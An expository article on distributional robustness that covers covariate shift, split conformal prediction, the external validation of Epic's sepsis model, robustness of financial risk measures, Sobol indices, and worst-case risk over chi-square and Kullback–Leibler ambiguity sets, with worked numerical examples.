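# Distributional robustness and the validity of uncertainty estimates when inputs shift

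## Uncertainty statements and how shifts in inputs invalidate them

An estimate is distributionally robust if it stays accurate when the distribution of its inputs changes within stated limits. The distribution is the set of possible cases and how often each occurs. Hospitals, insurers, engineers and software developers compute error rates, failure probabilities and margins of error from one body of data, then rely on them for cases from another place or a later year. Researchers on distributional robustness study how wrong these figures can become and what analysts can do about it.

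An uncertainty statement attaches a rate to a prediction. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain claims that it will rain on about 30% of the days that get this figure. A developer who offers 95% prediction intervals claims that about 95% of them will contain the true value. The statement is valid if the stated rate matches the rate that occurs. But a rate always describes a particular population of days or predictions, and people often apply it to a different population from the one it was computed for.

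### Reference, deployment and shift

The reference distribution is the one that produced the data behind an estimate. The deployment distribution is the one under which people use the estimate, and they usually do not know it in advance. Any difference between the two is a shift. Shifts mostly have ordinary causes. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, mention historical data and differences in sensing conditions, populations and tasks. Statisticians can measure the size of a shift with several distances.

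In a covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. This happens when a clinic starts to see older patients but a 70-year-old patient is exactly as likely to be ill as before. If a new strain of a disease makes the same symptoms more dangerous, those probabilities change too, and the term no longer applies.

Risk is the expected loss, or the average loss over a distribution. If every error has a loss of 1 and every correct answer has a loss of 0, the risk is the error rate. Some analysts prefer another summary of the losses, such as a quantile. The 95% quantile is the smallest value with at least 95% of the distribution at or below it. If the 95% quantile of a repair bill is 400 euros, at least 95% of bills are 400 euros or less. Coverage is the probability that a prediction set (an interval or a list of possible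 labels) contains the true outcome.

People use "input parameters" for three different things. The first is the numbers used to calculate an estimate. A traveller who works out a 5% chance of missing a flight has assumed, among other things, a probability of a traffic jam, and those numbers may be wrong. The second is the data a model receives, which can be noisy. A camera that reads number plates gets sharp images in dry weather and blurred ones in rain. The third is the mix of cases. A learner who passes a driving test on quiet suburban roads will meet a different mix in city traffic. A change in any of the three is a change of distribution. A different jam probability gives a different distribution of journey times, rain changes the distribution of images, and city driving changes how often a driver meets each situation.

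### Sampling error and error from shift

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 cases, some routine and some hard.

| Group | Test cases | Errors | Error rate | Share in the test | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 16 | 2% | 80% | 50% |
| Hard | 200 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% | | |

The overall error rate is 56 in 1,000, or 5.6%. The usual 95% interval adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(0.056 × 0.944 / 1,000), about 1.4 percentage points, which gives 4.2% to 7.0%. Suppose the classifier is then used where half the cases are hard. If the group rates stay at 2% and 20%, the true error rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%, far outside the interval. This is purely a covariate shift, because the mix of cases has changed but the classifier's error rate on each kind of case has not.

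A natural reaction is to ask for a bigger test. With 100,000 cases in the same proportions the interval narrows to about 5.5% to 5.7%, and the true rate in deployment is still 11%. The total error of the estimate splits into two parts:

estimate − deployment risk = (estimate − reference risk) + (reference risk − deployment risk)

The first bracket is sampling error, which typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of test cases n grows. The second depends only on how the two distributions differ, not on n, and the standard interval doesn't account for it. Because a larger test narrows the interval, a smaller shift can put the true rate outside it. With 1,000 cases, the share of hard cases has to rise from 20% to about 28% before this happens. With 100,000, a rise to 21% is enough.

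The developer could publish the two group rates and let each user reweight them. This works well when the groups are known, the user knows the local mix and nothing else has changed. Separate rates also show how little data the test had on hard cases, where 40 errors in 200 give a rate of 20% with an interval of roughly 14% to 26%. Often, though, nobody has labelled the groups that matter. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) consider an analyst in 2015 who trains two standard models to predict who uses healthcare. The models had nearly identical accuracy on fresh 2015 data, so an analyst with only those figures would have had no reason to prefer either, but their accuracy diverged sharply on data from later years.

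### Split conformal prediction

The interval in the two-group example concerns an average over many cases. For a single new case, the most widely used recipe for a prediction set with a guaranteed rate is split conformal prediction. It needs no assumption about the model and very little about the data, so it shows clearly how much the little that remains has to carry. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the procedure, in which α is the miss rate that the user will accept:

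1. Fit a model on one part of the data and hold out n other cases that played no role in the fitting.
2. Choose a score, a number that is higher the worse an outcome fits the model's prediction, and compute it for each held-out case.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one with rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold. For 99 cases and α = 0.1 the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th of the 99 scores.
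4. For a new case, include in the prediction set every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

For a model that predicts journey times, the score can be the absolute error in minutes. If the 90th smallest of 99 errors is 12 minutes and the model predicts 40 minutes for a new trip, the prediction set runs from 28 to 52 minutes. For a classifier, a simple score is one minus the probability it gives the true label.

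The resulting coverage is at least 1−α and, if no two scores tie, at most 1−α + 1/(n+1). These bounds still hold when the model is bad, but its large errors on the held-out cases raise the threshold and widen the sets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) stress in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the sets can become infinite. This can also happen when there are too few held-out cases. With 8 held-out cases and α = 0.1, the required rank is 9, but there are only 8 scores, so the set must include every possible value.

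The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the cases, including the new one, were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, but so do some dependent ones. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck, for example, are exchangeable even though each card revealed changes the odds for the next.

The proof ranks the new case's score, computed for its true outcome, together with the 99 held-out scores. The same fixed rule produced all 100, so if the cases are exchangeable, the scores are too. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, because the test point has "no special status" among the calibration data (*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning*, 2025). The new score therefore has rank 90 or lower with probability 90/100. When it does, at most 89 held-out scores are below it, so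 it cannot exceed the 90th smallest of them, and the set contains the true outcome. The formula uses n+1 because the ranking includes the new case.

The argument needs exchangeability only to conclude that the new case's score is "equally likely to have any rank". If the new case comes from a deployment distribution with more hard cases, its score tends towards the top ranks, and the probability of 90/100 is no longer guaranteed. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple classifier score tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often, so overall coverage falls when hard cases become more common. Suppose that a 90% set covers 96% of routine cases and 66% of hard ones. Coverage averages 90% at the test's mix of 80% routine and 20% hard cases, but drops to 81% at an even mix. The sets look the same as before, and the user learns of the shortfall only after enough true outcomes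 have come in.

The guarantee averages over possible draws of the held-out cases, so sampling error may make the threshold from a developer's particular 99 cases somewhat too low or too high. If the draws are independent and there are no ties, coverage varies across sets of 99 cases with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Long and colleagues therefore use a stricter, calibration-conditional guarantee, which requires all but a small fraction of possible calibration sets to reach the target. More held-out cases reduce this variation but not the loss from 90% to 81%.

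So the theorem applies only when the data are exchangeable. *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025), which applies the method to financial risk, proves the rank guarantee under exchangeability and adds that the proof does not assume the study's market data are exchangeable. Some conformal methods reweight the scores or raise the threshold to allow for some shifts, but they need information about the shift that plain split conformal prediction does not require.

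### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American vendor of hospital record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic measured the model's accuracy by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83, based on data from three sites.

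*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64). At the alert threshold used in the study, the model flagged about a third of the patients who had sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. Epic disputed the findings and argued that a higher threshold would have suited doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold could reduce false alarms, but it would not change the AUROC, which does not depend on any threshold.

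Much of the gap probably comes from how sepsis and its onset were defined, rather than from differences between patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, explains that Epic's developers counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out scores that came after clinicians had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. A different definition changes the outcome for a given set of inputs, so this is not a covariate shift, and no reweighting of Epic's patients would have corrected for it.

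The mix of patients also seems to matter. A later study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these factors, but one team evaluated all nine, so differences in definitions probably don't explain the variation in performance.

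The spread across hospitals is a larger version of the two-group example. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list an AUROC of 0.54 at one of the nine hospitals, from 233,875 patients, and 0.72 at another, from 172,929. Each figure has a 95% interval about 0.01 wide, but neither interval indicates how well the model performs at the other hospital. Across eleven sites the pooled AUROC is 0.65, with an interval of 0.61 to 0.70 that lies entirely below Epic's. Five of the eleven sites fall outside the pooled interval because it describes uncertainty about the average, whereas a hospital considering the model needs to know how it will perform there. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run such models silently on their own patients first.

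In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Tuning brings the reference distribution closer to the deployment distribution, but Epic also changed the type of model and the outcome it is trained to predict, so the improvement has more than one possible cause. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. They call this consistent with Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86, but three of the four systems fell outside that range, two above it and one below. The score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another, so even after tuning, an alert threshold chosen at one system could not be relied on to catch the same share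 of cases at another.

Measured performance still depends on the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored 198,494 encounters with the second version of Epic's model and compared the same scores with three official definitions. The AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on the definition. The patients and the model were identical, so the difference of 0.09 between the highest and lowest values came only from the choice of outcome. As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 organizations with 731 hospitals using the second version, while more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

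## What it means for a risk estimate to be stable

The accuracy of Epic's sepsis model varied widely between hospitals, but their patients also differed widely. Stability is a more modest requirement than consistent accuracy across such different populations. An estimate is stable if a small change in the input distribution changes it only a little. Which estimates are stable depends on what counts as a small change, and specialists in financial risk disagree about that.

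### Hampel's definition

Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, gave the definition on which most later work builds. It concerns the law of an estimate, which is the distribution of values an analyst would get by drawing sample after sample of n cases and computing the estimate from each. Let F be the reference distribution and d a distance between distributions. The estimate is qualitatively robust at F if for every tolerance ε > 0 there are a δ > 0 and a sample size n₀ such that, for every distribution G,

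d(F, G) ≤ δ implies d(law of the estimate under F, law of the estimate under G) ≤ ε for all n ≥ n₀.

An estimate is stable if a small change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate. The limit on the change in the data, δ, must be the same for all large samples. Suppose one case in a million has an enormous loss. A sample of 100 cases has a 99.99% chance of containing none of them, so at that size even the average loss looks stable. A sample of 10 million will contain about ten. Since the same δ must work for both sizes, an estimate doesn't count as stable just because small samples are unlikely to include the rare cases.

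Hampel used the Prokhorov distance. Work on financial risk often uses the simpler Lévy distance, which compares cumulative curves, which show the share of outcomes at or below each value. Shifting one curve left and up by ε, and right and down by ε, gives the two edges of a band. The Lévy distance is the smallest ε for which the other curve fits inside that band. Two distributions are therefore close if all their outcomes differ slightly, or if a tiny share of outcomes differs by any amount.

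### A rare catastrophe

Suppose that a loss of 1 is certain. Now add a 0.1% chance that the loss is 10,000 instead.

| Risk measure | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% quantile | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1 | 10.999 | about 10 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 1 | 200.98 | about 200 |

After the change, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of 0.1% with a loss of 10,000 and 4.9% with a loss of 1, so their average loss is (0.1 × 10,000 + 4.9 × 1) / 5 = 200.98. The Lévy distance between the two distributions is only 0.001. It would still be 0.001 if the loss of 10,000 were 10 billion, because the distance depends on how much probability moves far away, not how far it moves.

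The mean isn't robust in Hampel's sense, because a catastrophe with probability p and size 10/p raises it by about 10 however small p is. The average of the worst 5% fails for the same reason, and the third measure, which is the most stable, misses the catastrophe.

### The conflict with pooling

A risk measure is a rule that turns a loss distribution into one number. In finance, the quantile is called value at risk, and the average of the worst losses is called expected shortfall. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, found a way to check Hampel's condition without considering samples. Their result covers estimates made by applying the risk measure directly to past data. If such an estimate converges to the right value as data accumulate, it is robust at F exactly when the risk measure is continuous at F. Continuity means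 that the measure's value for G approaches its value for F as G approaches F in Lévy distance.

The quantile is continuous at any distribution that determines it uniquely, but it can jump at others. For example, if a loss is either 1 or 10,000 and the probability of 10,000 rises from 4.9% to 5.1%, the 95% quantile goes from 1 to 10,000. Expected shortfall isn't continuous at any distribution, so its historical estimate is never robust.

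Cont and colleagues also show that robustness conflicts with subadditivity, the rule that pooling risks must not raise total risk. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100. The 95% quantile of each is 0, because each has a 96% chance of losing nothing. The chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the quantile of the pair is 100. Expected shortfall gives 80 for each loan and 103.2 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. Emmer, Kratz and Tasche (2015) point out in *What is the best risk measure in practice?* that a firm that uses quantiles can't be sure that the sum of its units' figures is an upper bound on its overall risk. Some distributions avoid this problem, such as the normal distribution, for which the quantile is subadditive at any level above 50%.

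Continuity and subadditivity conflict for these risk measures, which are all weighted averages of quantiles. Expected shortfall at the 95% level, for example, gives equal weight to every quantile above 95% and none to the rest. Such a measure is continuous only if it gives no weight to the most extreme quantiles, and it is subadditive only if the weights never fall as the losses get worse. A measure that met both conditions would give zero weight to the worst losses and no more to milder ones, so all its weights would be zero, which is impossible for a weighted average.

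The result assumes that almost any change in the loss distribution is possible, which Cont and colleagues call quite restrictive. Under their definition, the analyst can limit G to a set of plausible distributions, and a smaller set makes robustness easier to achieve. If a contract caps every loss at 10,000, then moving a probability p can change the mean by at most 10,000 × p, and both the mean and expected shortfall become continuous. The theorem is therefore less of a concern for an insurer with firm policy limits than for one without them.

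Where no such cap exists, the choice may depend on what the risk estimate is for. Cont, Deguest and He (2011), in *Loss-based risk measures*, find the same conflict for measures that count only losses. They suggest that robustness may matter more to a clearing house, which sets margin requirements frequently and whose members would not accept wild swings in them, while the reward for diversification may matter more when deciding how to spread investments. Regulators also differ in their choices. Wang, in *Robustness issues on risk measures*, lists the quantile for the EU's Solvency II insurance rules, expected shortfall for the Swiss Solvency Test, and both for the Basel banking rules.

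A measure that ignores the tail also creates a bad incentive. A trader judged by the 95% quantile can sell insurance against a one-in-a-thousand disaster, collect the premium and report no extra risk. *Trade-Off Between Robust Risk Measurement and Market Principals* (2011) claims more generally that robust risk measures always generate pathological financial positions, which it calls "Good Deals".

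### Degrees of robustness

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, reply that Hampel's notion is unsuitable for tail risk. Any loss distribution, however heavy its tail, has distributions with capped losses arbitrarily close to it in Lévy distance. A robust measure must give nearly the same value to both, so it must be insensitive to the tail. They add that the financial crisis showed how dramatically people can underestimate risk when they misjudge the tail. They also object to sorting measures into "robust" and "not robust", since the second class ranges from the mean to measures far more sensitive to extreme losses.

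Their solution keeps the form of Hampel's definition but changes the distance between data distributions:

d_ψ(F, G) = Prokhorov distance between F and G + |average of ψ under F − average of ψ under G|

Here ψ is a weight function that grows with the size of the loss, such as |x|^p / p. With p = 1, the rare catastrophe lies at a distance of 0.001 + 9.999 = 10 from the certain loss of 1, so a rise of 10 in the mean is no longer a large reaction to a small shift. With p = 2, the distance is about 50,000. Krätschmer and colleagues require robustness only within families of distributions where losses beyond a sufficiently high common cutoff contribute little to any member's average ψ.

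The index of robustness is 1 divided by the smallest p that makes the measure robust, or by the lower limit of such p if there is no smallest. A risk measure is convex if mixing two positions never gives more than the weighted average of their risks. For convex measures, p is the lowest power, starting from 1, such that the measure stays finite for every loss whose p-th power has a finite average. The mean and expected shortfall have an index of 1, the highest that any convex measure can reach. A measure that adds a multiple of the p-th-order downside spread to the expected loss has an index of 1/p. When p = 2, the spread resembles a standard deviation and the index is 1/2. The entropic risk measure, which averages exponentials of the losses, has an index of 0. Hampel's robustness corresponds to an infinite index. Koch-Medina and Munari (2014), in *Law-invariant risk measures*, show that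 convex measures exist for every threshold p from 1 to infinity, so robustness comes in a continuum of degrees.

But the index is coarse. It is 1 for both the mean and the average of the worst 5%, although the catastrophe raises the mean by 10 and the average of the worst 5% by 200. A shift that moves losses by w on average can change the mean by at most w and the average of the worst 5% by at most w / 0.05 = 20w, and the catastrophe reaches both limits. An analyst who needs to know the size of the change therefore needs a bound as well as an index. *Quantitative Statistical Robustness for Tail-Dependent Law Invariant Risk Measures* (Wang, Xu and Ma, 2020) derives explicit bounds on how far the distribution of an estimate can move for a given change in the data, and shows that under mild conditions these apply to expected shortfall and several other tail-dependent measures.

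Whether a risk estimate should react to large losses depends on why an analyst wants it to be stable. If large losses in the data are mostly recording errors, the estimate should not react to them. Emmer and colleagues argue that in finance and insurance these losses are real, and that insurers may monitor large claims more accurately than small ones. They therefore use the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount by which one has to move losses to turn one distribution into another. Expected shortfall is continuous under this distance, and they conclude that it is a good risk measure even though it is difficult to estimate and check.

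That seems right as an account of what a risk measure should respond to, but the new distance doesn't make the user any safer. More measures count as stable under it because it classes fewer shifts as small, and the analyst now has to know that the tail of the deployment distribution is close to that of the reference distribution. Data often can't show this. A sample of 1,000 observations from the distribution with the catastrophe has a 37% chance of containing no catastrophe, and it then looks exactly like a sample from a distribution where the loss is always 1.

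### Properties that resemble stability

An estimate can have low sampling variance, meaning that repeated samples from one distribution give similar estimates, without being robust. For example, if the loss is always 1, every sample mean is exactly 1 and the sampling variance is zero, yet the mean is not robust at that distribution. Robustness is also separate from the amount of data an estimate uses. Emmer and colleagues note that with 100,000 simulated losses, expected shortfall at the 99% level uses the worst 1,000, while the quantile depends on a few losses near rank 99,000. Expected shortfall may therefore use more data than the quantile even though it is less robust.

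Resistance to outliers is stability against bad values in the sample. Hampel's paper also introduced the breakdown point, roughly the smallest share of the data that, if corrupted, can move an estimate arbitrarily far. It is one half for the median, about 5% for the 95% quantile, and zero for the mean, because one bad value is enough. Trimming extreme values protects an estimate from typing errors, but it also removes any real catastrophes, which may happen again in deployment.

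Local sensitivity is a derivative, so in general it describes only very small changes. In the two-group example, the error rate is 2% + 18% × the share of hard cases, so each extra percentage point of hard cases adds 0.18 percentage points to the error rate. Because this relation is linear, the derivative also correctly predicts the 11% error rate at an even mix. In the catastrophe example, however, the derivative of the 95% quantile with respect to the catastrophe's probability is zero until that probability reaches 5%, where the quantile jumps.

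For risk measures, Cont and colleagues (in the 2010 paper) define the sensitivity to a loss of size z as

S(z) = limit, as ε → 0, of [risk of the mixture − risk of F] / ε

where the mixture consists of F with weight 1 − ε and a certain loss of z with weight ε. This is close to the effect of adding one observation to a large sample. They tried it on 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio from the bank Société Générale. The 99% quantile was 8.887 million dollars and expected shortfall 9.291 million, so the two hardly differed. But one added loss of 20 million raises expected shortfall by about 12%, and a larger one would raise it further without limit, while its effect on the quantile is bounded. The method of estimation matters as much as the measure. If the analyst fits a normal distribution and reads the quantile from it, the sensitivity grows with the square of the added loss,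 and the quantile's advantage is gone.

In the philosophy of science, robustness analysis usually means checking whether independent methods agree. If several unrelated ways of counting molecules give the same number, an error in any one of them is unlikely to explain the result. Agreement supports a conclusion only to the extent that the methods could fail independently, and methods that share a reference distribution can fail for the same reason. Methods that agree can also stop agreeing when the data shift, as the two healthcare models of Namkoong, Ma and Glynn did.

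### Sobol indices

Engineers and environmental modellers often ask which uncertain input matters most to a model's output. Sobol indices answer this by dividing up the output's variance. For independent inputs, the first-order index of input k is

S_k = Var(E[output | input k]) / Var(output)

The numerator measures how much the expected output varies as input k varies, with the other inputs averaged out. The total index also includes the variance that input k causes in combination with other inputs.

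Suppose a traveller's delay is the sum of a traffic delay and an airport queue, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 20 minutes. Each has a variance of 20²/12 = 33.3, so each index is 50%. If the traffic delay instead ranges uniformly from 0 to 40 minutes, its variance is 40²/12 = 133.3, and the indices become 80% for traffic and 20% for the queue. Traffic now matters more than the queue, although the model is the same sum and only the assumed distribution of one input has changed.

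So a Sobol index is itself an estimate that may or may not be stable. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, observe that modellers usually choose the input distributions from limited data or knowledge, and offer a way to test how much the choice matters:

1. Compute the indices as usual, from many runs of the model with random inputs.
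2. Calculate the derivative of an index with respect to the input distributions, and use it to find the small change in those distributions that alters the index most.
3. Make this change larger, up to the point where the recalculated indices become too noisy.
4. Reweight the existing runs to get the indices under the changed distributions.

The test needs no new runs of the model, which helps when one run takes hours. But it keeps each input within its original range, so an analyst who assumed a traffic delay of at most 20 minutes can't use it to see the effect of a 40-minute delay. Hart and Gremaud therefore suggest starting with a wide range and putting more of the probability near the best guess.

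### Leamer's criterion

A risk estimate can be stable without being valid, so stability alone can't be the goal. Suppose an analyst reports an error rate of 5% for every classifier. This estimate has zero sampling variance and a zero derivative, and outliers and shifts don't affect it, but it is useless because it would be 5% even for a classifier that is always wrong. An estimate should change when the risk changes, and the user needs to know by how much.

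The economist Edward Leamer proposed a criterion along these lines in the 1980s. He worried about economists who tried many statistical models and published the one they liked. He wanted them to choose a neighbourhood of alternative assumptions, work out the conclusion under each, and report the resulting interval. An inference is credible, on his view, if the neighbourhood is wide enough to be believed and the interval is narrow enough to be useful. When Leamer applied this approach to 1950 murder rates across US states, he found that conclusions about whether the death penalty deters murder depended largely on what the researcher already believed.

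In the two-group example, letting the share of hard cases vary from 19% to 21% gives error rates from 5.4% to 5.8%. This interval is narrow, but few users would believe that their mix is so close to the test's. Allowing any share from 0% to 100% is entirely safe, but it gives an interval from 2% to 20%, which may be too wide to act on. A range from 20% to 50% gives error rates from 5.6% to 11%, which is useful to someone who can tolerate 12% errors and has good reason to expect a mix in that range. The constant estimate of 5% has no advantage here, because Leamer's interval must contain the conclusion that actually follows from each assumption.

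By this criterion, the 95% quantile supports a stable conclusion in the catastrophe example. At least 95% of losses are no higher than 1 for any probability of the 10,000 loss from 0 to 0.1%. That may be all that someone planning for an ordinary day needs, but someone who wants to know whether a firm can survive needs a measure that includes the catastrophe. Over the same range of probabilities, the mean runs from 1 to about 11, and the average of the worst 5% of losses runs from 1 to about 201. The upper end of each interval is the worst-case risk over that set of distributions.

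## Sets of plausible distributions and the worst-case risk over them

In the last examples only one number could vary, the share of hard cases or the probability of a catastrophe, so the worst case was the upper end of an interval. When the whole distribution can change, the analyst must first say which distributions are plausible and then find the worst of them. Distributionally robust optimization is the branch of mathematics that studies this problem. It replaces the risk under the reference distribution F with the highest risk in a set 𝒜 of plausible distributions, which the technical literature calls an ambiguity set:

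worst-case risk = sup of E_G[loss] over all G in 𝒜

Here E_G[loss] is the average loss under the distribution G. The supremum, or sup, is the smallest number that the average loss does not exceed under any distribution in the set. It equals the maximum when the average loss under some distribution in the set reaches it.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Herbert Scarf with pioneering this approach in 1958. Scarf asked how much stock a seller should order if the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. A cruder approach, robust optimization, ignores probabilities and looks for the worst single outcome. This is equivalent to treating every distribution as plausible, because the worst distribution puts all its probability on the worst outcome. Any classifier that sometimes errs then has a worst-case error rate of 100%, so the worst-case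 risk is informative only if the set excludes many distributions.

### Evaluation and training

In evaluation, the model is fixed and the analyst wants to know its worst-case risk. In training, the developer chooses the model that makes the worst-case risk as low as possible:

minimum over models of [sup of E_G[loss of the model] over all G in 𝒜]

Suppose the developer in the two-group example could switch to another classifier, with error rates of 5% on routine cases and 11% on hard ones. On the test's mix of cases, its error rate is 6.2% and the original's is 5.6%, so ordinary training would select the original. If every mix is plausible, the worst-case error rate is 20% for the original and 11% for the alternative, so robust training would select the alternative. The alternative has the lower error rate whenever more than 25% of cases are hard.

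Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, train models by alternating two steps. First, they gradually alter copies of a training case in directions that raise the loss, with some random noise and a penalty for moving far from the original. Then they adjust the model to reduce its loss on the altered copies. A heavier penalty keeps the copies closer to the original, much as a smaller radius would.

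A set that is too wide affects training and evaluation differently. Robust training can succeed with an unrealistic set if the resulting model works well in deployment. In evaluation, the worst-case risk is the result itself, so a set full of shifts that can't happen makes the result wrong. The rest of this section concerns evaluation.

### Limits on averages

The oldest sets contain every distribution that matches a few fixed averages, or moments. Suppose an airline knows only that delays on a route average 10 minutes and are never negative. The probability of a delay of at least 60 minutes is then at most 10/60, or about 17%. The worst distribution gives a delay of exactly 60 minutes with probability 1/6 and no delay otherwise. This bound is Markov's inequality, and Kuhn and colleagues point out that it solves a distributionally robust problem.

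Knowing more about the distribution shrinks the set. If the airline also knows that the standard deviation is 10 minutes, a delay of 60 minutes is 5 standard deviations above the mean, and Chebyshev's inequality limits its probability to 1/5², or 4%. If the distribution also has a single peak, the limit falls to 4/(9 × 5²), or about 1.8%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019) treats such restrictions on shape as a separate class.

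Moment sets suit an analyst who has a few summary figures and no data. With plenty of data, they waste information, because very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, and the set includes many that the data rule out. Kuhn and colleagues say that this problem led researchers in the 2010s to sets that contain every distribution within some distance of a reference distribution. An analyst can shrink such a set by reducing its radius.

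### Reweighting the observed cases

A developer with 1,000 test cases can ask how the error rate would change if some kinds of case became more common and others rarer. Let h be the weight of a case, meaning its probability under G divided by its probability under F. At an even mix in the two-group example, each hard case has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each routine case a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. An f-divergence measures how far the weights are from 1:

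D_f(G, F) = E_F[f(h)]

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The set of plausible distributions is a ball that contains every G with D_f(G, F) ≤ ρ, where ρ is the radius. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) names two prominent cases, the chi-square divergence and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The chi-square divergence here uses f(t) = ½(t − 1)². (Kuhn and colleagues leave out the ½, so their radius is twice as large for the same set.) The distance from the test's mix to an even mix is then 0.8 × ½ × 0.375² + 0.2 × ½ × 1.5² = 0.28.

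The worst case over a chi-square ball has a simple formula. Because the weights average 1 under F,

E_G[loss] − E_F[loss] = E_F[(h − 1)(loss − mean loss)] ≤ √E_F[(h − 1)²] × √variance ≤ √(2ρ · variance)

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product. The second holds because E_F[(h − 1)²] is twice the divergence. The worst-case risk is therefore at most

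mean + √(2ρ · variance)

The bound is exact if the weights h = 1 + √(2ρ/variance) × (loss − mean) are never negative, since these weights turn both inequalities into equalities. They are nonnegative when ρ is at most variance / (2 × (mean − lowest loss)²). For larger ρ, the formula relies on negative probabilities and can overstate the worst case.

In the two-group example, the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.056 × 0.944 = 0.0529. At a radius of 0.05, the worst-case error rate is 5.6% + √(2 × 0.05 × 0.0529) = 12.9%. The formula is exact in this example up to a radius of about 8.4, where the worst-case error rate reaches 100%. At a radius of 0.05, the worst distribution gives each error a weight of 2.3 and each correct answer a weight of 0.92.

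This calculation lets errors become more common within each group. If only the mix of groups can change, every routine case counts as a loss of 0.02 and every hard case as a loss of 0.20. The variance is then only 0.8 × 0.036² + 0.2 × 0.144² = 0.0052. The same radius of 0.05 gives a worst-case error rate of 7.9%, which occurs when 33% of cases are hard.

### The Kullback–Leibler ball

The Kullback–Leibler divergence uses f(t) = t log t and equals E_G[log h]. To find the worst case, choose a number λ > 0 and reweight the cases in proportion to e^(loss/λ). This is exponential tilting. Call the tilted distribution T and let M = E_F[e^(loss/λ)], so the weights in T are e^(loss/λ)/M. Any other distribution G then satisfies

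KL(G, F) = KL(G, T) + E_G[loss]/λ − log M

Since KL(G, T) can't be negative and KL(G, F) is at most ρ, rearranging gives

E_G[loss] ≤ λρ + λ log E_F[e^(loss/λ)]

This holds for every λ, so the smallest value of the right-hand side over λ is also an upper bound. This bound is exact, because choosing λ so that T lies at distance ρ and setting G = T gives equality. (If the radius is so large that no such λ exists, the worst case is the highest possible loss.) This formula, called a dual, replaces a search over all distributions in the ball with a search over the single number λ.

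At a radius of 0.05 in the two-group example, the best λ is about 0.98. Each error then has about 2.8 times the weight of a correct answer (e^(1/0.98)), and the worst-case error rate is 14.2%. The chi-square ball with the same radius gave 12.9%, so a radius means little without the divergence used to measure it.

The term λ log E_F[e^(loss/λ)] is the entropic risk measure from the discussion of stability, where it had a robustness index of 0. If the loss is heavy-tailed, so that the probability of a large loss falls only as a power of its size, the average of e^(loss/λ) is infinite for every λ. The worst-case risk over a Kullback-Leibler ball is then infinite at every positive radius, while over a chi-square ball it is finite as long as the loss has finite variance. An analyst who uses the observed sample in place of F won't notice this, because no reweighting of the sample can give an average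 above its largest loss.

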